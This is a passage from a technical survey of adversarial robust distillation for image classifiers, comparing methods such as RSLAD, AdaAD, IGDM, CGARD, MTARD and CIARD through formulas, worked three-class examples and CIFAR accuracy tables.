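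The main comparison with ARD somewhat favored RSLAD. ARD scored 49.19% with its original 200 epochs, while RSLAD trained for longer, and about half a point of RSLAD's 2.30-point lead came from the extra training.

Soft labels in the attack do not always help. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues' method DARWIN, described in *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, also matches the teacher on the partly attacked images that PGD produces before reaching x*. When the attack used true labels, the ResNet-18 students scored 52.24% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 27.26% on CIFAR-100. When it used the teacher's soft labels, they scored 52.33% and 27.13%. The main advantage of soft labels here is that the trainer can use unlabelled images.

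### AdaAD: searching for disagreement

RSLAD uses one target for every point within the budget around x. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, objected that even a robust teacher's output varies within that region. A student that has to give the same output everywhere must therefore be smoother than its teacher, and they argued that this excess smoothness costs accuracy. Their method, AdaAD, takes the teacher's output from the attacked image, both during the attack and afterwards:

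$$x^* = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x+\delta)\,\|\,s(x+\delta)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x)\,\|\,s(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x^*)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big)$$

The attack now looks for the point where the student and teacher disagree most, and the student learns to agree with the teacher there. The student may still classify that point correctly. Huang and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the clean term.

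With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student trained with AdaAD reached 85.58% clean accuracy and 51.37% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 83.52% and 48.66% for RSLAD. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD raised clean accuracy from 59.55% to 62.19% but lowered robust accuracy from 27.77% to 26.74%.

AdaAD also works with a much larger search radius during training. Huang and colleagues raised the training radius from 8/255 to 32/255 and still tested at 8/255. Every other method fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy. A change of 32/255 can alter an image substantially, but those methods still trained the student to give the same answer. AdaAD's clean accuracy hardly changed, and its robust accuracy rose to 54.23%. With a different teacher, the student reached 52.86%, compared with the teacher's 51.79%.

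Training is slower and takes more memory because every attack step now needs a gradient through the large teacher as well as the student. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, measured AdaAD at 10.62 minutes per epoch on CIFAR-100. Replacing its attack with ordinary PGD on the student alone cut the time to 2.26 minutes and more than halved memory use.

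Robust accuracy also fell, from 28.06% to 25.62%, even though the student still matched the teacher's output on the attacked image. In the same setting, ARD scored 24.77% and RSLAD 26.76%. Moving the target to x* therefore helps little unless the attack searches for disagreement with the target as it moves, which probably explains why it had failed for Goldblum and colleagues. Similarly, Dong and colleagues' simplest version, which used the teacher's output at x* as the target but attacked with the true label, scored 50.66%, slightly below their RSLAD student's 51.19%.

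### One training step with three classes

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, the image shows a cat, and the teacher's output on the clean image is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). For simplicity, suppose also that the attack can choose between only two altered images, A and B, and that the temperature is 1.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's output | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) |
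| Teacher's output | (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) | (0.68, 0.26, 0.06) |
| ARD attack loss | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| RSLAD attack loss | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| AdaAD attack loss | 0.09 | 0.24 |

ARD and RSLAD choose A, where the student misclassifies the cat as a dog. AdaAD chooses B, although the student still classifies B correctly. On A, the teacher also splits its probability between cat and dog, so the two networks roughly agree. On B, the student gives "frog" a probability of 0.35, while the teacher gives it 0.06.

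The update then depends on the target. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* shows, the gradient of the matching loss with respect to the student's raw scores is the student's probabilities minus the target's. On A, the three possible targets give:

- True label: (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) − (1, 0, 0) = (−0.70, 0.60, 0.10)
- Teacher on the clean image: (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) − (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) = (−0.40, 0.35, 0.05)
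- Teacher on A: (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) − (0.50, 0.42, 0.08) = (−0.20, 0.18, 0.02)

Training moves the scores against the gradient, so all three targets raise "cat" and lower "dog", by decreasing amounts. If the trainer could subtract the gradient directly from the scores, the student's probability for "cat" would rise from 0.30 to 0.59 with the true label, 0.46 with the teacher's clean output and 0.38 with its output on A. (In reality the trainer changes the weights, which also affects every other image.)

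AdaAD would make its update on B, where the gradient is (−0.23, −0.06, 0.29). This would mainly lower the student's probability for "frog", which is higher than the teacher's, while still allowing the student to match the teacher's uncertainty between cat and dog.

### IGDM: matching how the output changes

ARD, RSLAD and AdaAD bring the slopes of the student's output closer to the teacher's only indirectly, by comparing the two networks at one attacked point. Lee and colleagues added a term that compares the slopes themselves. (Hongsin Lee is the first author both of this paper and of the later work with Chung.)

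A robust network is almost linear over small distances. If z(x) is its vector of raw scores and J is the matrix of their gradients with respect to the input, then

$$z(x+\delta) \approx z(x) + J^\top\delta, \qquad z(x-\delta) \approx z(x) - J^\top\delta$$

Subtracting one from the other leaves approximately 2Jᵀδ, so the difference between two outputs reveals the slope along δ without any gradient calculation. The Indirect Gradient Distillation Module, or IGDM, takes δ from the attack of whichever method it extends, and adds a penalty to that method's loss:

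$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} + w\,D\big(z_s(x+\delta)-z_s(x-\delta),\; z_{t'}(x+\delta)-z_{t'}(x-\delta)\big)$$

D measures distance, and the weight w grows steadily during training. KL, L1 and L2 gave nearly the same results as choices of D. If the teacher's score for "cat" falls by 1 between x − δ and x + δ while the student's falls by 3, the penalty is positive even when the two networks agree at x.

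The linear approximation holds for robust networks. When Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to the inputs of three robust teachers, the approximation error was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the total output. In a network trained without attacks, this error grew throughout training, so the method would not suit a teacher trained that way.

The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 students. The CIFAR-10 teacher is the helpful WideResNet-34-10 from the previous section, and the CIFAR-100 teacher is a WideResNet-28-10.

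| Base method | CIFAR-10 alone (%) | With IGDM (%) | CIFAR-100 alone (%) | With IGDM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.04 / 49.49 | 85.18 / 50.20 | 61.51 / 24.77 | 61.62 / 28.79 |
| RSLAD | 83.59 / 52.13 | 83.67 / 53.10 | 60.22 / 26.76 | 62.06 / 29.78 |
| AdaAD | 84.74 / 52.79 | 84.83 / 54.02 | 64.43 / 28.06 | 64.44 / 30.32 |

Robust accuracy rises in every case, by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 4 points on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy stays level or improves. Lee and colleagues tuned w separately for each combination but left the base methods at their published settings, which favours IGDM. Tuning cannot explain the larger gains, though, because when they added IGDM to ARD on CIFAR-100 and varied the maximum of w from 20 to 300, robust accuracy stayed between 27.85% and 28.79%, at least 3 points above ARD alone.

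Two further experiments with ARD on CIFAR-100 support the explanation. When Lee and colleagues penalised the difference between the actual input gradients, robust accuracy never exceeded 25.33%, and large penalty weights severely reduced clean accuracy. They attribute this to the difficulty of matching gradients pixel by pixel. They then replaced the teacher's difference with zero, which trains the student only to be flat, and reached at most 25.98%. The student therefore benefits more from learning how the teacher's output changes than from flatness alone.

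IGDM can also reduce AdaAD's training time. With a faster attack on the student alone, AdaAD plus IGDM scored 29.34% and took 3.36 minutes per epoch. Full AdaAD scored 28.06% and took three times as long.

### CGARD: a second image that suits the teacher

The methods so far take the teacher's output either from the clean image or from the one that attacks the student. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, added a second altered image on which the teacher is at least as confident in the true label as it was on the clean one. Their method, CGARD, searches for both images together. Writing x° for the teacher's image, it solves

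$$\max_{x^*,\,x^\circ}\; \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x^*)\,\|\,t'(x^\circ)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x^\circ)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}\big(t'(x^\circ),y\big)\le \mathrm{CE}\big(t'(x),y\big)$$

with both images within 8/255 of x. Each of the 10 steps moves both images so as to increase the disagreement between the student on x* and the teacher on x°. If a step makes the teacher less confident than on the clean image, x° returns to the clean image before the next step. The student then learns from the teacher's output on both:

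$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x^\circ)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x^*)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.7$$

Because the gradient is the student's output minus the target, these two terms have the same effect as a single term with an averaged target. Suppose x* is image A from the example, and the teacher's output on x° is (0.78, 0.18, 0.04). The averaged target is then 0.3 × (0.78, 0.18, 0.04) + 0.7 × (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), or about (0.58, 0.35, 0.07). CGARD moves AdaAD's target towards the true class on images where the attack has also confused the teacher.

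Li and colleagues justify the second image with a bound. If changing the input by r moves each of the teacher's raw scores by at most Lr, and the teacher's cross-entropy at a point is c, then reversing its answer requires a perturbation of at least

$$\frac{-\log(e^{c}-1)}{2L}$$

Raising the teacher's probability for the true class from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the numerator from 0.41 to 1.39. The teacher's answer is then more secure, but the student may not learn more from it. Lee and Chung's work gives some reason to doubt that it would, since very confident targets led to robust overfitting in their student networks. Li and colleagues used one moderately robust WideResNet-34-10 per dataset, so their results do not show how CGARD would perform with a highly confident teacher.

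In the CIFAR-10 ablations, the joint search mattered most. A simpler version, which found the teacher's image first and then attacked the student with that target fixed, reached 84.25% clean accuracy and 51.01% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.96% and 52.46% for the joint search. With the joint search, either training term alone gave about 51.8% under AutoAttack, so using both added roughly 0.6 points.

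### Which choices move which accuracy

Li and colleagues also retrained the earlier methods with the same teachers, so their results are the most convenient common comparison, although they do not include IGDM. Each cell gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (%) | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 (%) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 (%) | MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
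| ARD | 83.29 / 50.01 | 81.80 / 48.67 | 58.44 / 26.42 | 57.25 / 26.02 |
| RSLAD | 82.98 / 51.49 | 83.11 / 50.28 | 56.55 / 28.00 | 56.78 / 26.94 |
| AdaAD | 84.28 / 52.02 | 83.86 / 49.95 | 58.91 / 27.80 | 57.95 / 25.55 |
| CGARD | 82.96 / 52.46 | 82.19 / 50.86 | 56.93 / 28.49 | 56.79 / 27.66 |

Moving from ARD to RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft label in the attack as well as the target, raises robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points in all four settings, with no consistent effect on clean accuracy. Moving from RSLAD to AdaAD raises clean accuracy by 0.8 to 2.4 points in every setting, but robust accuracy improves in only one and falls by 1.4 points in another. This fits Huang and colleagues' argument that a fixed target lowers accuracy, but it undermines the claim that a moving target also makes students more robust.

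CGARD has the highest robust accuracy in every column, but its clean accuracy is 1.2 to 2.0 points lower than AdaAD's. Compared with RSLAD, it gains 0.5 to 1.0 points of robustness with about the same clean accuracy in three settings, and its clean accuracy is 0.9 points lower in the fourth.

The weight on clean images most directly controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Lee and colleagues gave three quarters of AdaAD's loss to the clean term on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 64.43% to 66.48% and robust accuracy fell from 27.82% to 25.51%. With ARD, Goldblum and colleagues gave the true labels a weight of only 5%, which raised clean accuracy by 2.1 points and lowered accuracy under PGD by 4.1 points.

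Many of the differences between methods are small enough that chance could matter. CGARD's lead over AdaAD in the first column is 0.44 points, or 44 of the 10,000 test images. The sampling error on a single accuracy of about 52% is half a point, and variation between training runs adds to it. Li and colleagues report one figure per method and no spread across runs. But CGARD beat the best competing method in all four settings, by 0.44 to 0.72 points, which would be less likely if the true difference were zero.

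Three papers, two of them with the same first author, provide a rough check, because they include results for the same WideResNet-34-20 teacher and ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Huang and colleagues (%) | Lee and colleagues (%) | Lee and Chung (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.03 / 48.07 | – | 85.57 / 48.78 |
| RSLAD | 83.52 / 48.66 | – | 84.12 / 50.58 |
| AdaAD | 85.58 / 51.37 | 85.47 / 52.47 | 85.10 / 52.43 |
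| AdaAD with IGDM | – | 85.50 / 53.45 | – |
| IGDM, as later rerun | – | – | 85.31 / 52.55 |

The same method's robust accuracy varies by up to 1.9 points between papers because of differences in implementation and settings as well as chance. AdaAD still leads RSLAD with this teacher, by 2.7 points in one paper and 1.9 in another. IGDM's lead over AdaAD is less certain, at 1.0 point in the original paper and 0.1 in Lee and Chung's rerun. The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, where IGDM averaged 24.81% over three training runs and AdaAD averaged 23.15%. The improvements from ARD to RSLAD and from AdaAD to IGDM on CIFAR-100 therefore have reasonable support, but a half-point lead on CIFAR-10, such as CGARD's, needs repeated runs to confirm.

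## Balancing the losses from two teachers

The methods in the previous section take their soft labels from one robust teacher. In 2022 Zhao, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, added a clean teacher. Their method, MTARD, attacks the student using the true label, as ARD does, and then trains it on two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,s(x)\big) + w_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t'(x^*)\,\|\,s(x^*)\big), \qquad w_c + w_r = 1$$

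The clean teacher t labels only clean images, and the robust teacher t′ labels only attacked ones. The loss weights w_c and w_r are hard to choose because a change to the student that reduces one loss can increase the other.

### Why the two losses conflict

Some features help a model on clean images but hurt it on attacked ones. For example, a linear model might add up weighted inputs and answer "cat" when the sum is positive. If one input is typically 0.02 in pictures of cats, raising its weight by 10 raises the cat score by 0.2. An attacker with a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can lower that input to −0.011, and the same increase in weight then lowers the score by 0.11. Raising the weight therefore reduces the loss on clean images but increases it on attacked ones. An input of 0.10 causes no conflict at this budget because it stays positive under attack, but it would at four times the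 budget.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied how this conflict depends on the budget. They measured it by multiplying the lengths of the clean and adversarial gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. They proved an upper bound that grows with the square of the budget, and in a linear classifier of handwritten ones and twos the measured value grew almost that fast. They also found the conflict in ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their remedy changes the direction of the update, but the gains they report for it are harder to trust, because one of their networks scored 74% under PGD at 8/255 and still 70% at 32/255, which suggests that the attack was failing.

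*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative. Suppose the student has only two parameters, the clean gradient is (2, 1) and the robust gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −1, so they conflict. With a weight of 0.5 on each loss, the combined gradient is (0.5, 1), and a small step against it lowers both losses, the clean one four times as fast. With a clean weight of 0.8 and a robust weight of 0.2, the combined gradient is (1.4, 1), and the step raises the robust loss. Any clean weight between 1/6 and 2/3 lowers both losses here, but no weighting would if the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions.

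### Why equal weights can favour the clean teacher

Equal weights do not give the teachers equal influence. An untrained student gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so its distillation loss is log 10 minus the entropy of the teacher's output. If a clean teacher gives the right class 0.99 and a robust teacher gives it 0.55, with the rest split evenly among the other nine classes, the starting losses are about 2.22 and 0.63. The gradient for the right class's score is −0.89 with the clean teacher and −0.45 with the robust one, so the clean teacher has about twice the effect.

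The clean task is also easier, because the student can use features that are too weak to survive an attack. A fixed weight does not change when the student starts to rely on these features. Zhao and colleagues warned that if one teacher dominates, the student may hardly learn from the other and may even forget what it learned.

In *MMT-ARD* (2025), a method for models that link images with text, adding a clean teacher at a fixed weight to a single robust teacher raised clean accuracy by 10.18 points but lowered robust accuracy by 23.02 points.

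### Adjusting the loss weights

MTARD changes the weights during training according to how far each loss has fallen. It records both losses at the first step and divides every later value by the starting one:

$$\tilde{L}_i(k) = \frac{L_i(k)}{L_i(0)}, \qquad r_i(k) = \frac{\tilde{L}_i(k)^{\beta}}{\tilde{L}_c(k)^{\beta} + \tilde{L}_r(k)^{\beta}}$$

$$w_i(k) = 0.025\,r_i(k) + 0.975\,w_i(k-1)$$

Here k is the training step, and i is c for the clean loss or r for the robust loss. The loss that has fallen proportionally less gets more weight.

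Suppose both weights are 0.5, the clean loss has fallen to 0.3 of its starting value, and the robust loss has fallen to 0.6 of its starting value. Zhao and colleagues set β to 1, so r_c is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or one third. The new clean weight is 0.025 × 0.333 + 0.975 × 0.5, or about 0.496, and the robust weight is about 0.504. With β at 2, r_c would be 0.2 and the clean weight would fall further.

Each update changes the weights only slightly, but there are enough updates for the weights to follow the losses closely. If the relative losses stayed at 0.3 and 0.6, the clean weight would move halfway to one third in about 27 updates, and an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches at the paper's batch size of 128.

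The rule equalises the two losses' progress since the start of training, which is a rather arbitrary target because it depends on neither the student's accuracy nor how much robustness the user needs. Two losses that have both halved get equal weight whether the student's robust accuracy is 55% or 35%.

### Adjusting the temperatures

The successor method, B-MTARD, keeps this control and adds another for the difference in the teachers' confidence. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, adjust each teacher's temperature so that the two teachers' outputs have similar entropy. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, who later reimplemented it, write the rule with the student's entropy as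 the reference point:

$$\tau_t \leftarrow \tau_t - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(t(x)) - H(s(x))\big)$$

$$\tau_{t'} \leftarrow \tau_{t'} - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(t'(x^*)) - H(s(x^*))\big)$$

A teacher's temperature rises by 0.001, flattening its probabilities, if its output is more certain than the student's on the same images, and falls by 0.001 if its output is less certain. This form of the rule brings the teachers' entropies closer together only if the student is about equally uncertain on clean and attacked images.

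The earlier scores of 10, 4 and 0 for BMW, garbage truck and carrot give an entropy of 0.02 at a temperature of 1 and 0.68 at a temperature of 4. Raising the temperature makes the clean teacher's starting loss smaller and its soft labels more informative. It doesn't change which class the teacher ranks first, so it cannot resolve cases where the two teachers favour different classes. The rule can also lower the robust teacher's temperature. This carries some risk, as Lee and Chung found that confident robust teachers cause robust overfitting.

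### What each control contributes

Zhao, Wang and Wei tested the controls separately with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The figures are weighted robustness, the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. The two PGD columns use the variants from Mądry and colleagues and from TRADES. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the network's raw scores.

| Controls | PGD, Mądry variant (%) | PGD, TRADES variant (%) | CW (%) |
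|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.18 | 69.92 | 67.50 |
| Loss weights only | 69.05 | 70.48 | 68.10 |
| Temperatures only | 69.61 | 71.07 | 68.89 |
| Both | 69.94 | 71.30 | 69.04 |

The temperatures account for most of the improvement. Alone they add 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the loss weights. Once the temperatures are in place, the loss weights add only 0.2 to 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

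An average also hides the separate changes in clean and robust accuracy. A student that gains four points of clean accuracy and loses two points of robust accuracy improves its weighted robustness by one point, as does a student that gains one point of each.

### Signs that the balance has failed

MTARD's results show how much information an average can hide. Zhao and colleagues compared it with RSLAD, which uses only the robust teacher. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD.

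| Student and dataset | RSLAD (%) | MTARD (%) | Change in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.99 / 53.94 | 87.36 / 50.73 | +0.1 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 83.20 / 53.25 | 89.26 / 44.16 | −1.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 58.25 / 31.19 | 64.30 / 24.95 | −0.1 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 59.01 / 30.19 | 67.01 / 25.14 | +1.5 |

Across the four settings, the clean teacher and the adaptive weights raised clean accuracy by an average of 5.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by the same amount. The second row is the clearest case of lost balance, because that student was less robust than a MobileNetV2 that Zhao and colleagues trained adversarially without a teacher (46.84%). *MMARD* (2025), a later distillation method, cites the same drop and concludes that trading robust accuracy for clean accuracy has no advantage where robustness is required.

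Testing with a weaker attack can hide the loss of robustness. The Square attack queries the network repeatedly without using its gradients. Under this attack, the same MobileNetV2 student scored 79.73% and RSLAD's scored 71.11%, although RSLAD's scored higher under PGD. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so when an attack seldom succeeds, the network with the higher clean accuracy tends to score higher.

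The choice of loss weights can also make the student worse. When *MMT-ARD* added an adaptive normalisation loss to its fixed-weight pair of teachers, clean accuracy rose further but robustness almost disappeared. Weighting the teachers by the robust teacher's confidence, and relying on the clean teacher when that confidence was low, worked better. Compared with using the robust teacher alone, this raised clean accuracy by 1.52 points and the sum of clean and robust accuracy by 1.74, so robustness barely changed.

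*CIARD*, which adds a push term to the two-teacher loss, cites B-MTARD as evidence that the conflict persists. With a MobileNetV2 student under the single-step FGSM attack, B-MTARD gained 0.95 points of robust accuracy over MTARD and lost 0.17 points of clean accuracy. This is weak evidence, since 0.17 points is 17 test images and the gain is larger than the loss.

### Two teachers and an information bottleneck

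The method that Takahashi and colleagues published in July 2026 also uses two teachers, but gives them fixed weights and has the student copy internal features as well as outputs. It builds on the information bottleneck, a principle for choosing an internal representation Z of an input X with label Y:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

I(A;B) is the mutual information between A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A good representation in this sense predicts the label but keeps little else about the image, which should leave an attacker fewer irrelevant details to exploit. Both terms are hard to compute in a deep network, so an earlier method, Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), replaces the label term with the cross-entropy between the student's predictions and a robust teacher's soft labels, and the compression term with a penalty on the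 distance between the teacher's features and the student's.

Takahashi and colleagues added a clean teacher in two ways. Their Double Distillation takes soft labels from both teachers but features only from the robust one:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x), t(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(s(x^*), t'(x^*)\big) + \beta\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\big\|F'_i(x^*) - F_j(x^*)\big\|^2$$

F′ᵢ denotes the robust teacher's features at layer i, and Fⱼ denotes the student's features at layer j, after a transformation that makes them comparable. The learned attention matrix A sets how strongly each teacher layer guides each student layer. Joint Distillation adds a similar feature term for the clean teacher on clean images. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, the clean teacher's soft labels get a tenth of the weight.

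Takahashi and colleagues used a ResNet-18 variant as the student and 10-step PGD as the training attack. They tested the student with FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack. The table gives clean and AutoAttack accuracy, and "balanced" means that they replaced the fixed weights with B-MTARD's two controls.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, robust teacher only | 83.62 / 51.78 | 58.28 / 29.04 |
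| Double Distillation | 84.08 / 51.69 | 59.09 / 28.26 |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02 / 51.89 | 59.45 / 28.79 |
| Double Distillation, balanced | 85.12 / 50.37 | – |
| Joint Distillation, balanced | 86.77 / 47.14 | – |

With fixed weights, adding the clean teacher raises clean accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points and lowers robust accuracy by at most 0.8 points. These effects are small and no repeated runs are reported, but the trade-off is better than MTARD's. Training with both teachers takes about one and a half times as long as IBD, which takes 260 minutes.

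The attention matrix seems to matter little. In the CIFAR-10 runs behind the two unbalanced rows, its entries became equal after about a dozen epochs. Removing it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about half a point in both methods and changed clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

Adding B-MTARD's controls then undid much of the benefit. Joint Distillation gained 2.75 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.75 points of robust accuracy. The loss-weight rule probably explains part of this change. It keeps the clean weight at 0.1 only if the relative robust loss is nine times the relative clean loss, and any smaller ratio raises the clean weight. Takahashi and colleagues kept the fixed weights for their main method. They judge methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which penalises imbalance more than the plain average does. For Joint Distillation, the controls lowered the harmonic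 mean from 64.16 to 61.09 and the plain average by only one point.

### A point on the trade-off

Adjusting the loss weights selects a point on the conflict and does not remove it. If the weights settle and the student stops improving, the two weighted gradients must cancel:

$$w_c\, g_c + w_r\, g_r = 0$$

The gradients then point in opposite directions, so no small change to the student lowers both losses. The student is therefore at least locally on the Pareto front, the set of students for which neither loss can be lowered without raising the other. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) lists loss balancing among the methods for finding a single Pareto-optimal solution.

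*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) points out that the shape of the front determines which points a fixed weighting can reach. Suppose three students have clean and robust losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.1). None of them beats another on both losses. With weights that sum to 1, the middle student's weighted loss is always 0.6, while at least one of the others scores 0.5 or less, so no fixed weights would select the middle student. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) fitted 100,000 linear models with random weights to a three-task problem and missed much of the balanced middle of the front for this reason. Adaptive weights could in principle hold a student in that region, because they respond whenever one loss falls behind, but the student would still be on the same front.

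Adaptive weights should also be compared with stronger baselines than usual. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with ordinary regularisation, matched or beat complex multi-task methods. Zhao and colleagues compared their adaptive weights with only one fixed setting, 0.5 for each teacher. Joint Distillation's fixed weight of 0.1 for the clean teacher gave a better balance under AutoAttack than the adaptive rule.

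The temperatures are different because they change the targets and therefore the losses. Adjusting them could produce better students, which is consistent with their accounting for more of B-MTARD's improvement. But the published ablation gives only averages, and in tests by Takahashi and colleagues, using the two controls together made students more accurate on clean inputs but less robust.

A larger student also reduces the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Compared with IBD, a Joint Distillation student with 1 million parameters gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.7 points under AutoAttack. A student with 21 million parameters gained 1.2 points and lost 0.2. Part of the trade-off therefore seems to come from limited capacity.

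Even removing the gradient conflict may not be enough to improve the student. Waseda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a classification loss and a second loss that kept its internal features similar on clean and attacked images. The cosine between the two gradients was only 0.06. Stopping the second loss from altering the clean features raised the cosine to 0.68, but clean accuracy fell from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Accuracy improved only when they also gave clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values using batch averages. Clean accuracy then reached 85.51% and AutoAttack accuracy 49.30%. Sharing those layers was a separate problem that changing the loss weights would not have fixed.

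The most recent evidence comes from *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which studies adversarial training without a teacher. *ExGrad* measured how a small trial step along each of three gradients changed the network's margin on attacked images, then chose the best combination for each batch. The gradients came from clean images, attacked images, and attacked images with the network's weights also perturbed. The clean gradient's coefficient soon became negative in nearly every batch. MTARD cannot give the clean gradient a negative coefficient, because its weights always lie between 0 and 1.

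On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by 3.84 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 1.75 points over a strong baseline, so a better way of combining gradients can improve both. But a trade-off remained. The method has a radius that limits how far the coefficients can depart from equal weights. When Ye and colleagues increased it from 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.75% to 79.77% and AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.25% to 49.96%.

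## Pushing the student away from the clean teacher's errors

MTARD and its successors use the clean teacher only on clean images, because strong attacks make most of its predictions wrong. CIARD also uses those wrong predictions, as examples of what the student should avoid. It keeps MTARD's two loss terms and subtracts a third, which grows as the student's output on an attacked image moves away from the clean teacher's wrong output.

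### The loss and the push algorithm

With t for the clean teacher, t′ for the robust teacher and s for the student, *CIARD* defines the student's loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x), t(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(s(x^*), t'(x^*)\big) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Push}\big(s(x^*), t(x^*)\big)$$

The first two terms pull the student towards its teachers, as in MTARD. The trainer computes the third, the push loss, in four steps for each batch:

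1. Run the clean teacher on the attacked images and compare its answers with the true labels.
2. Keep only the images that it misclassifies.
3. Divide both networks' raw scores on these images by a temperature of 4 and turn them into probabilities.
4. Compute KL(s‖t) between the two softened outputs.

The true label only determines which images count. No term in the loss compares the student's output with the label, so on attacked images the student has to learn the right answer from the robust teacher.

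The algorithm in the supplement to *CIARD* starts α and β at 0.5 and then updates them with MTARD's adaptive rule. The push weight λ is 1 by default and doesn't adapt.

### Which answers the push rewards

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the attacked image shows a cat. The clean teacher's softened output is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so it answers "dog". (Without softening, it would give "dog" a probability of about 0.9995.) The table shows the push value for three possible student outputs, also after softening. The last column gives the direction in which the push moves the student's three softened scores. For class k, this is

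$$s_k\Big(\log\frac{s_k}{t_k} - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,t)\Big)$$

| Student's output | Student's answer | Push value | Effect on cat, dog and frog scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | dog | 0.16 | +0.28, −0.27, −0.02 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | cat | 0.78 | +0.61, −0.53, −0.08 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | frog | 1.46 | −0.15, −0.35, +0.50 |

The student that predicts "frog" gets the largest reward, although it is just as wrong as the clean teacher. The push also makes this student worse by further raising the probability of "frog" and lowering that of "cat". The push helps in the first two rows because the student already gives "cat" much more probability than the clean teacher does.

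The push rewards "cat" and "frog" equally here, because the clean teacher gives both the same probability. A student with output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) would also earn 1.46. If the clean teacher's output were (0.15, 0.8, 0.05), the push would favour the wrong answer, since complete confidence in "frog" would earn 3.0 and in "cat" only 1.9. In general, the reward is highest for the class that the clean teacher gives the lowest probability. That class is unlikely to be the true one if the teacher still partly recognises the animal.

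The push also has no effect on a student that copies the error exactly. Every entry in the last column is zero when the two outputs are equal, and small when they are close. Something else must therefore start moving the student away from the clean teacher's answer before the push can speed up that movement.

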